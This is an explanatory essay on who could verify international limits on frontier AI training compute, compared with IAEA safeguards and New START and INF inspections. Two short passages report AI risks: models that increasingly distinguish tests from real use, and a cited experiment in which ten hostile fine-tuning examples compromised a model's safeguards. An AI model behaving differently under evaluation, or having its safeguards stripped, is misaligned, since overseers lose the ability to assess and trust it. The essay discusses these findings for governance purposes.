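# Who should govern verified limits on frontier AI: a new international agency or a treaty, compared with the IAEA

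## What would be limited, and what the choice of institution decides

Under a verified limit on frontier AI, states would agree to cap the development of the most capable AI systems and accept checks on their compliance. No such agreement is in force. Advocates often call the body that would do the checking an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Others would have the leading AI states check one another under a treaty, or give the work to existing organisations, and some oppose binding limits altogether. The institution's tasks would depend on what states limit.

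### Frontier AI and training compute

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "general-purpose AI" for systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. Frontier AI means the most capable of these systems at a given time. Developers train such a system rather than programming it line by line. They feed a very large body of data through a model and adjust the strengths of its internal connections (its "weights") until its answers improve. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, skilled labour and computing power.

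Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and usually written as a power of ten, so 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. FLOPS, with a capital S, instead measures the speed of a chip or cluster in operations per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites 10^20 FLOPS for a cluster and 10^25 FLOP for a training run as figures used in regulatory proposals. A cluster of that speed would finish that run in about 28 hours at full speed.

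For scale, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The largest training runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of the safety report.

Lawmakers already use such numbers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, lists the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is in force, and a United States reporting threshold of 10^26, which became void when the government revoked the executive order behind it. Both thresholds allow larger training runs, but a developer that crosses the EU's must notify the European Commission, test the model and manage its risks. The proposed international limits would go further by making training runs above some number illegal everywhere.

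### Why the proposals limit compute and not capability

Governments worry about what an AI system can do, but a rule that directly forbade dangerous capabilities would be hard to verify. Testers can check for a capability only once the model exists, and their tests are poor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system is in practice. It also reports that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that a test for known dangers cannot rule out an unknown one.

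Rival states would face a further difficulty in verifying what a model can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an inspector must be as capable as the inspected to verify capabilities, but not to verify physical things. A nuclear inspector can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being able to build a bomb. An inspectorate that had to assess a frontier model's capabilities would need people and tools close to the level of the laboratory that built it.

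Compute is easier to get hold of. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, give four reasons for regulating by it:

- more compute has tended to produce more capable models;
- a developer can estimate the figure before training begins;
- outsiders such as cloud providers can potentially check it without seeing trade secrets;
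- it rises with cost, so the burden falls on the richest developers.

Chips also matter, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones, which inspectors can find and count. How well that counting could work is a large, separate question.

Everyone in this literature treats compute as only a stand-in. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that an ideal agreement might permit frontier development only with a "safety case" (a structured argument that a system is safe) and international approval. They analyse compute thresholds instead because AI safety is not yet understood well enough to apply that rule.

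Training compute is also becoming a worse stand-in for capability. Developers now draw more capability from further training after the main run and from extra computation when the model is used (inference). Ansari argues that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in one design may need only 10^24 in another that makes up the difference at inference, and the EU and US thresholds do not cover inference. Extending a treaty to cover it would not be simple. Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI at the point of use and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself, which is the adversary an arms control treaty has to assume.

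Training scale is also a poor guide to what people do with existing models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten hostile training examples, costing under $0.20, were enough to compromise a commercial model's safeguards. A cap on large training runs would not prevent this. Such a cap limits the development of more capable systems, so its value depends on states adopting it before the systems they fear have been built.

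### The main kinds of limit

The most detailed proposals come from people who think the danger is extreme. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards AI far beyond human ability as a likely cause of human extinction. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, but it is still a useful example because it includes every main kind of limit and gives numbers for each.

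A **cap on training compute** is the simplest limit. The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. The cap is severe, at about a hundredth of the compute used in the largest runs of 2025, and DeepSeek-R1 would have exceeded it.

**Limits on chip clusters** apply to equipment rather than to training itself. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. A milder version is a registry, in which owners declare their clusters and may use them as before. Cluster limits and training caps support each other, since a training cap is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are.

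A **ban on certain research** is the most contentious item. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they include it because they cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, what takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and their agreement requires no monitoring below 10^22. So either the cap has to keep falling or the research that erodes it has to stop. Checking such a ban would rest on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence about the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills, rather than on counting chips.

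A **pause with conditions for ending it** would keep the other limits in place until those conditions were met. The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest include a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and a consensus that the methods work. Somebody would have to decide when the world had met those conditions. That is a much greater power than the right to read a meter in a data centre, so the choice of institution matters more for a pause than for a registry.

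### Setting, verifying, judging, enforcing

Writers who ask who should "govern" a limit usually treat several jobs as one. Al Ramiah and colleagues separate three of them by comparison with tax. The tax code sets the rule, payroll withholding enforces it in advance, and audits verify it afterwards. Their "enforcement" includes licences and chips that block forbidden work. In arms control, the word more often refers to what happens after a breach, and that narrower sense makes it easier to see who does what. The tax comparison leaves out a fourth job, which is deciding whether the evidence amounts to a violation.

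The nuclear case shows how far apart these jobs can lie:

- **Setting the rule.** States did this themselves in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), whose text UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, publishes. States without nuclear weapons undertook not to make or acquire them.
- **Verifying it.** This means collecting and weighing evidence on whether a state complies, and it falls to the inspectors and other staff of the IAEA.
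- **Judging a violation.** Under the Statute of the IAEA, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Board consists of member states, and it is the Board that finds a state in breach, as a rule by majority vote.
- **Enforcing.** The Board can cut off the agency's own assistance and call for the return of material. Beyond that it reports to the UN Security Council, and the rest is up to governments.

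International civil servants in this arrangement therefore do one of the four jobs, and diplomats do the other three. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, lists a common complaint against an "IAEA for AI", that the IAEA has struggled to enforce its findings. This may be a good argument against relying on the nuclear regime as a whole, but it is a weaker one against having an inspectorate, since a treaty with no agency would leave the same governments to deal with violations.

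An AI agreement could let an agency's staff help set the limits as well as verify compliance. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, would create an International Superintelligence Agency whose Director-General could change the training cap immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless a council of 15 states approved it.

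### A treaty can create an agency or borrow one

An international agency of this kind is created by a treaty, so the choice between an agency and a treaty is partly a false one. A treaty is a binding written agreement between states. An international organisation is a body that states set up, normally by treaty, with its own organs, budget and staff. The IAEA's Statute is such a treaty. Its first article reads "The Parties hereto establish an International Atomic Energy Agency", and the United Nations Treaty Series (1957) includes it as No. 3988. An international conference approved the Statute on 23 October 1956, and it came into force on 29 July 1957.

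The NPT followed in 1968 as a separate treaty and created no organisation. Its Article III requires each party without nuclear weapons to conclude an agreement with the IAEA and accept its safeguards, the accounting and inspections the agency uses to check nuclear material. The drafters could rely on the IAEA because it already existed and its Statute had from the start allowed it to apply safeguards "at the request of the parties" to arrangements states made between themselves.

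The nuclear regime has at least three layers of law: the IAEA's Statute, the NPT, and an agreement between the IAEA and each state (or group of states) it inspects. A government can take part in one layer but not another. India, for example, sat on the commission that prepared the IAEA's launch but never signed the NPT.

AI has no existing agency that a treaty could use in this way. The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It gives this as its reason for creating an agency in the treaty itself. But creating an agency is only one of several approaches states have used for other weapons and hazards.

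| Form | Who checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty with a joint commission | The parties check one another, and the commission discusses disputes | Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), 1991 |
| Treaty with its own organisation | Staff of the new organisation | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 |
| Treaty that assigns checking to an existing agency | Staff of that agency | NPT, 1968 |
| Framework convention with protocols | Left to the later protocols | Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, 1985 |
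| Treaty without verification | No agreed procedure; each state relies on its own intelligence | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |

The slogan "IAEA for AI" is ambiguous in a second way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a proposal for four types of international AI institution: one to assess the science, one to set standards and monitor compliance, one to spread access to the technology, and one to conduct joint safety research. The IAEA appears there as a model for monitoring, and its nuclear fuel bank as a model for access. Someone who wants an IAEA for AI may therefore want inspections or help for poorer countries, but only inspections are relevant to whether anyone keeps to a limit.

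Apart from the legal point, the disagreement is one of degree. The MIRI agreement and the draft on If Anyone Builds It set almost the same limits, including the 10^24 cap and the 16 chips, but their institutions differ considerably. The If Anyone Builds It draft has a 15-member council and an agency with its own secretariat. In the MIRI agreement, Scher and colleagues start with a council of two, the United States and China, because they reason that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties must consent to changes. Their council has a technical body beneath it, and the agreement explicitly supports each country's own efforts to check the other.

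States must therefore decide how independent the checking body's staff should be, how much authority it should have, and how long it should last. Staff can answer to the organisation alone, as the IAEA's must (its Statute forbids them to take instructions from any government), or they can be each side's own officials. The body can be limited to reporting what inspectors saw, or it can also judge violations and move the cap. A commission can lapse with the treaty it serves, while an agency may outlive several treaties or, like the IAEA, exist for eleven years before its most important treaty. States can make these choices separately. They could create a permanent inspectorate with no power to judge violations, or a temporary commission whose inspectors may go almost anywhere.

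## How IAEA safeguards work

IAEA inspectors check nuclear material that governments own and handle themselves. The first plan for international control of nuclear energy would have barred governments from doing the dangerous work, and the present system grew out of that plan's failure.

### From the Baruch Plan to the NPT

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United States' plan to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every potentially dangerous nuclear activity, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted states to destroy existing bombs, all of them American, before the controls began, and it would not give up its veto. In December the commission endorsed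 the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted.

The plan asked for so much because the study behind it, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, had concluded on technical grounds that inspection alone could not make it safe for rival governments to run dangerous nuclear plants. The IAEA has worked since 1957 under the arrangement the report rejected, in which governments run the plants and the agency inspects them.

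By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain also had the bomb, and nobody expected international ownership any more. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech that December, President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would collect nuclear material from the powers' stockpiles and distribute it for peaceful use. The IAEA never became the large bank of nuclear material he described, but it kept his pairing of assistance with checks. Its Statute, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), requires it both to spread nuclear knowledge and to make sure its assistance does not "further any military purpose". The early safeguards covered only particular plants and shipments, so a country could have one reactor under inspection and another that was never inspected.

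The NPT, in force since 1970, widened the checks for most countries and divided states into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. The other parties agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear work. In return, they gained a recognised right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of good-faith negotiations on disarmament.

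The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections. Each later made a "voluntary offer" to accept some, partly because industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would burden only their own firms. Under these offers, the state lists some civilian plants, the IAEA selects a few of them, and the state may later withdraw material, so the inspections provide little assurance. For 2025, the agency concluded that material in the selected plants had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards as the agreements allow, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's annual safeguards statement.

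The IAEA has never limited the arsenals of the leading powers. The United States and the Soviet Union limited theirs through treaties with each other. A limit on frontier AI would have to bind the leading states first, whereas the nuclear system places the fewest obligations on its leading states.

### What a state declares

A state without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. The template is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153. It defines the aim of safeguards as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and the deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. Diversion to "purposes unknown" also counts, so inspectors can establish that material is missing without finding where it went.

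Every state must run a national system that measures and records its nuclear material, and the IAEA checks those records. Within 30 days of the end of the month in which its safeguards agreement takes effect, the state sends the IAEA an initial report on all the material it holds, which the agency uses to build an inventory. Full accounting starts when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so it excludes uranium still in the mine or ore mill. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A state can ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts, up to a national total of one kilogram for plutonium and similar material.

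The state also sends the agency the design of each nuclear plant, which for a new plant must happen before any nuclear material arrives. Inspectors then visit to compare the building with the drawings. The agency uses the design to divide the plant into **material balance areas**, zones where the nuclear material entering, leaving and held inside can be measured. A reactor may be a single area, while a large processing plant has several. If one step in a process is commercially secret, the state can ask the agency to draw a special area around it, so that inspectors measure what goes in and comes out without studying the step itself.

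After that, the operator records every change to the material in each area, and the state reports the changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month. From time to time the operator takes a physical inventory by measuring or counting the material present, and the state sends the IAEA the result within 30 days. The state must report any unusual loss without delay. It must also give advance notice of larger shipments abroad, normally two weeks before the operator starts packing, so that inspectors can measure the material and seal the containers.

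### Inspections, seals and cameras

INFCIRC/153 allows ad hoc, routine and special inspections. Inspectors use ad hoc inspections to check a state's initial report and international shipments. In routine inspections, which make up most of the work, they check whether the state's reports match the plant's records and whether those records match the material there. They weigh containers, measure radiation, take samples for laboratory analysis and check the calibration of the plant's instruments.

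During routine inspections, inspectors may visit only the "strategic points" agreed in advance and see only the relevant records. They give a day's notice for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice for most others, though they can make some visits unannounced. The state may reject individual inspectors and have its officials accompany those it accepts. If repeated rejections obstruct the work, the Board of Governors takes up the matter.

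The agreement also limits inspections to 50 inspector-days a year for each reactor. For a plant handling plutonium, the maximum is 30 × √E inspector-days a year, where E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. A plant that processes 8,000 kilograms a year could receive up to about 2,700 inspector-days, or nine inspectors working full time.

The agency can ask for a special inspection, which goes beyond these limits, when the state's information, including its explanations, is inadequate. It must consult the state first, and it gets the extra access "in agreement with the State". If they disagree and the matter is urgent, the Board can call on the state to act at once. The agency has hardly ever used special inspections.

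Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. After measuring a container's contents, an inspector seals it. If the seal is intact at the next visit, inspectors don't need to measure the contents again. Cameras over a storage pond record whether anyone has moved a fuel cask. The agency says both preserve "continuity of knowledge". In 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to a video shown in Vienna and reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

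### How much material, and how soon

The agreement uses the terms "significant quantities" and "timely detection" without giving numbers, so the agency set its own. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making one nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, including an allowance for losses in manufacture. The quantities below come from the agency's safeguards glossary, as reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The last two columns give the agency's detection goals and its estimates of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon.

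| Material | Significant quantity | Detect a diversion within | Time to make weapon parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from pure compounds |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month | As for separated plutonium |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year | 3–12 months |

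According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the estimates assume that a cheating state already has the secret plants it needs to convert the material, has tested the process with dummy components, and has built and tested every non-nuclear part of the bomb. Detection time should then roughly match conversion time.

The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of eight kilograms of plutonium within a month, but a state holding plutonium metal could make finished weapon parts in ten days. The eight-kilogram threshold is also high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms, and the United States government has since said that four could be enough. The numbers are a compromise between what would be safe and how often inspectors can reasonably visit.

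### The material balance and its limits

For each material balance area, the auditors compare what should be in stock with what is there. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

**MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Suppose a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium. It receives 8,000 kilograms, ships 7,900, and finds 340 in the closing inventory. According to its records, it should have 400, so 60 kilograms, or seven and a half significant quantities, are unaccounted for.

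A gap of 60 kilograms in a reprocessing plant's plutonium accounts may be only measurement error. Plutonium arrives inside highly radioactive fuel, dissolves in acid, clings to the pipes and leaves partly in the waste, and every measurement along the way has an error. The IAEA plans for a standard error of about 1 per cent of throughput at plants of this kind. For a throughput of 8,000 kilograms, that is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so a gap of 60 is well within the expected error.

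How large would a theft have to be for the accounts to reveal it? Assume that the errors follow the usual bell curve around zero. If the agency accepts a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest years, it must set its alarm at about 1.65 standard errors, or 132 kilograms. A real loss of exactly 132 kilograms would set off the alarm only half the time, since measurement error is as likely to shrink the apparent gap as to widen it. To trigger the alarm 95 per cent of the time, the loss must lie another 1.65 standard errors above the threshold:

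**Detectable loss = (1.65 + 1.65) × 80 kg = 3.3 × 80 kg ≈ 264 kg**

That is enough for 33 bombs by the agency's measure. The example plant is large but realistic, because the one Japan has been building at Rokkasho would separate about as much plutonium a year.

Calculating the material balance more often helps detect a sudden theft. With a monthly balance, the throughput is about 667 kilograms, the standard error falls to 6.7, and the detectable loss falls to about 22 kilograms, which is still nearly three significant quantities. But an operator who took two kilograms a month would stay far below the monthly alarm threshold and have 24 kilograms by the end of the year. Adding up the monthly results helps detect some of this gradual theft, but does little about an instrument that always errs in the same direction. Shutting down and cleaning out such a plant every month is also impractical,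 so the agency has to estimate much of the stock from instruments while the plant runs.

INFCIRC/153 makes accounting for nuclear material the measure "of fundamental importance" and backs it with seals and cameras. At a large plutonium plant, cameras and instruments that track each movement of material have to make up for much of what accounting misses. This problem hardly arises at most power reactors, where fuel comes in sealed assemblies with serial numbers, so an inspector can count them and tell whether any are missing.

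### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Better measurement of declared material would not have exposed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, which did more than any other to change the safeguards system. Iraq was a party to the NPT with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and the material it had declared was in its recorded location.

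After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the IAEA and a special UN commission far wider powers to search the country. They uncovered a weapons programme that had employed thousands of people and cost billions of dollars. Its engineers were developing centrifuges and enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the inspectors had no right to enter on a routine visit.

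Iraq had also planned to use the material under safeguards. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel and make a single bomb. Inspectors visited about every six months, and the planners meant to do the work between visits, but the war ended the attempt.

The larger failure was that inspectors had confirmed Iraq's declaration was correct but had hardly asked whether it was complete. The agency formally had the right to ask, because INFCIRC/153 covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities and permits special inspections. But it had no information to justify demanding one, and its inspectors routinely visited only the agreed points in declared plants.

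The agency first took the measures its existing agreements allowed, such as environmental sampling inside the plants it inspected. Other measures required new legal authority, so a committee of the Board, Committee 24, negotiated a standard text. The Board approved it in May 1997 as the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540). Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010) documents the negotiation.

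A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more than its nuclear material. It reports on its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, every building at a nuclear site, its plans for the next ten years, and the manufacture and export of specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts. A secret enrichment plant needs such equipment long before it holds any uranium that material accounting could show to be missing.

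The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access", which lets them visit any building on a nuclear site, and other places in the state if a question arises about them. They normally give 24 hours' notice, but this can be as short as two hours if they are already at the site. The state may cover equipment or restrict the inspectors' route to protect secrets, as long as they can still answer their question.

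Inspectors on these visits often wipe surfaces with a cotton cloth. Enrichment scatters microscopic uranium particles, which even a thorough cleaning may not remove completely, and a laboratory can measure the mix of isotopes in a single particle. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium to 4 per cent and the cloth picks up particles enriched to 60 per cent, the state has to explain them.

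The Additional Protocol applies only to states that agree to it. According to figures in Sada El-Balad, 138 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements in force also had an Additional Protocol in force at the end of 2025, 28 years after the IAEA Board approved the text.

### From evidence to an annual conclusion

Iraq also changed what the agency does with information. It had mostly audited one plant at a time. It now tries to judge whether everything it knows about a country fits together, and it draws on three streams of information:

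- what the state declares;
- what inspectors and their instruments find in the field;
- everything else, including scientific papers, trade data, commercial satellite images and intelligence that other governments hand over.

The IAEA may question a state or visit a site if a university publishes work on a process that the state has not declared, or if a customs record shows a shipment of unusual steel, though neither proves a violation. The agency also bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, according to Xinhua.

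The IAEA has no spies, so it may need intelligence from a government to find a well-hidden plant. This is awkward because that government may be a rival of the state under suspicion, with its own reasons for sharing some information and withholding some. Russia, among others, has objected to conclusions that draw on such intelligence. The agency tests it against its own findings before relying on it, but this takes time and is not always possible.

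The IAEA publishes its safeguards conclusions each year. The wording for each state depends on what that state has agreed to, and the 2025 conclusions show how much the level of assurance varies.

| Agreement in force | States | Conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation still under way | 63 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
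| Comprehensive agreement without Additional Protocol | 32 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated exemption for small holdings | 11 | None |
| Voluntary offer (the five nuclear-weapon states) | 5 | Material in selected plants remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as agreed |

The agency reported on Iran separately. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT and accept safeguards only on particular plants and material.

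The IAEA reported finding no sign of hidden nuclear work in 75 states. For another 95, it vouched only for what they had declared. It could have given the same assurance about Iraq in 1989, when Iraq had a secret weapons programme. Most of the 95 have little nuclear industry, and the IAEA has not finished evaluating many of them, so the weaker assurance does not imply suspicion.

The 11 states with no conclusion matter less, but they show how slowly the rules change. States with little or no nuclear material can sign a protocol that suspends most of their duties. According to an IAEA report to its members, the Board decided in 2005 that the original version left the agency too little access, but each state had to agree to the revised version. Fifteen had not done so by the end of 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Four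 more did so during 2025.

### The Board of Governors

The Board of Governors, which decides whether a state is in breach, has 35 member states. Some hold their seats because they have the most advanced nuclear technology, so the leading nuclear powers are always on the Board. The annual conference of all members elects the others, a changing group of states from each region. Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих* (2026) described this system when 11 new members joined in September.

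Under INFCIRC/153, the Board can act if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". It does not have to prove that a state has built or even tried to build a weapon. The Board can make this finding when a state blocks inspectors or cannot explain a gap in its accounts, even if no one finds the missing material. It must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, and must take account of how much assurance the inspections did provide. The finding cannot go to arbitration, unlike other disputes over the agreement.

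The Board has reported Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria, among others, to the Security Council. The Council can order sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, and these are the same five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons.

### Budget, staff and workload

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, of which €171.4 million is for verification, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). The rest pays for nuclear safety, help with nuclear power and medicine, and administration. The agency has 180 member states and about 2,500 staff, a few hundred of whom are inspectors. Salaries and benefits make up 74 per cent of its operating budget.

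The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2025 and carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 nuclear plants and other locations. Its verification budget comes to roughly €120,000 per location. A year earlier it had reported just over 3,000 verifications at more than 1,300 locations, so the number of locations has grown without an increase in verifications.

The IAEA's staff proposed raising the 2026 budget by 3.8 per cent to keep pace with inflation, but member states held it at the 2025 figure. The regular budget pays for inspections, but new equipment and methods increasingly depend on voluntary contributions from governments, according to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*. The agency listed another €51 million of verification work for 2026, including €11 million of capital investment, for which it had no regular funding.

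## How other arms control treaties check compliance

Under the treaties that limited the two largest nuclear arsenals, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, sent their own officers to inspect each other's bases and factories, with no international inspectorate. The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectorate. The nuclear test ban treaty is not in force but has a worldwide monitoring network. Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear plants alongside the IAEA. The ban on biological weapons has no inspectors.

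### The INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

A total ban is easier to check than a ceiling, because finding one forbidden missile proves a violation and inspectors don't need to know the exact total. The two governments still accepted far more intrusive inspections than ever before. Each declared the locations of its missiles, launchers and support sites, and what each site held. Inspectors checked those declarations, watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles, and returned to confirm that the sites had closed. Each side could also inspect the listed sites at short notice, up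 to 20 times a year at first, then 15, then 10.

The hardest case was a Soviet factory at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike, so American inspectors lived beside the factory for 13 years, up to 30 at a time. They watched the exits, measured vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and could X-ray missile canisters. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a plant in Utah. Neither team needed to see the production line, since a missile had to leave the factory before anyone could deploy it.

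The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban was permanent. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia later said the missile's range was just under 500 kilometres and showed foreign officers its launch canister, but this could not establish how far the missile could fly. The American case rested on intelligence that Washington largely kept secret, and neither side still had the right to inspect. The treaty's joint commission met twice over the dispute without settling it, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

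### How New START worked

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) took effect in February 2011 and replaced the first START treaty, which had expired in 2009. It limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not.

Twice a year, each government gave the other an updated database of its weapons and bases, including the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier. Between updates, the governments notified each other when an item moved or changed status, for example when a missile went into storage or, according to the Arms Control Association, when a heavy bomber spent more than 24 hours outside its home country. Each side therefore had a running list of the other's weapons, and its inspectors could check a missile's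 identifier against it.

The two sides also watched each other by **national technical means**, chiefly satellites. New START barred them from interfering with each other's satellites or hiding weapons from them. Each side could use satellites to count silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the first START treaty avoided this problem by assigning a fixed number of warheads to each launcher, which gave an upper limit but not necessarily a true count. New START counted the actual warheads, which required inspecting missiles in person.

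Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were "Type Two", at places with only non-deployed ones. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how inspectors checked warheads on a Type One visit. The host declared how many warheads were on each missile at the base, and the inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover each warhead to hide its design, but the inspectors could still see that it was there.

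The first START treaty allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, and New START allowed fewer. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* argues that the reduction matters less than it seems, because each inspection covered more and Russia had fewer sites left to visit.

Ten missiles a year is still a small sample. Suppose one side secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and the inspectors' choices were in effect random. Each choice would have a 90 per cent chance of missing the violation, so the chance of finding it within a year would be:

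**1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 per cent**

If only one missile in a hundred carried extra warheads, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. Inspections on this scale are good at exposing large violations but usually miss small ones. The two governments could accept that, because a few extra warheads would hardly change the balance between arsenals of 1,550. Missing a small violation might matter more under a cap on AI training, since a single illegal run could produce the forbidden system.

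Disputes and practical problems went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a group of American and Russian officials that was supposed to meet at least twice a year. Much of its work was technical. Its *Agreement Number 1* (2012), for instance, set procedures for demonstrating the equipment used to play back telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. The commission had no outside chairman and no majority voting, so it could decide only what both governments accepted.

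By February 2023 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections, exchanged 25,449 notifications (about six a day) and held 19 commission meetings, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). All the inspections took place in roughly the first nine years, since the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* already gives the figure of 328. The full quota for both sides over nine years comes to 324, so the two governments used practically every inspection they had.

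### How New START ended

Both governments agreed to pause the inspections in March 2020 because of Covid-19. In August 2022 the United States gave notice that it wanted to resume them. The next day Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt, arguing that American travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out. Washington denied this, and the State Department (2023) pointed out that Russia had not announced an inspection since February 2020. In November 2022 Russia called off a meeting of the commission, where the two sides could have discussed the dispute.

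President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, and his government accused the United States of seeking Russia's "strategic defeat". Russia stopped supplying data and most notifications, but it promised to stay within the treaty's limits and to keep announcing missile launches. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data and notifications in return.

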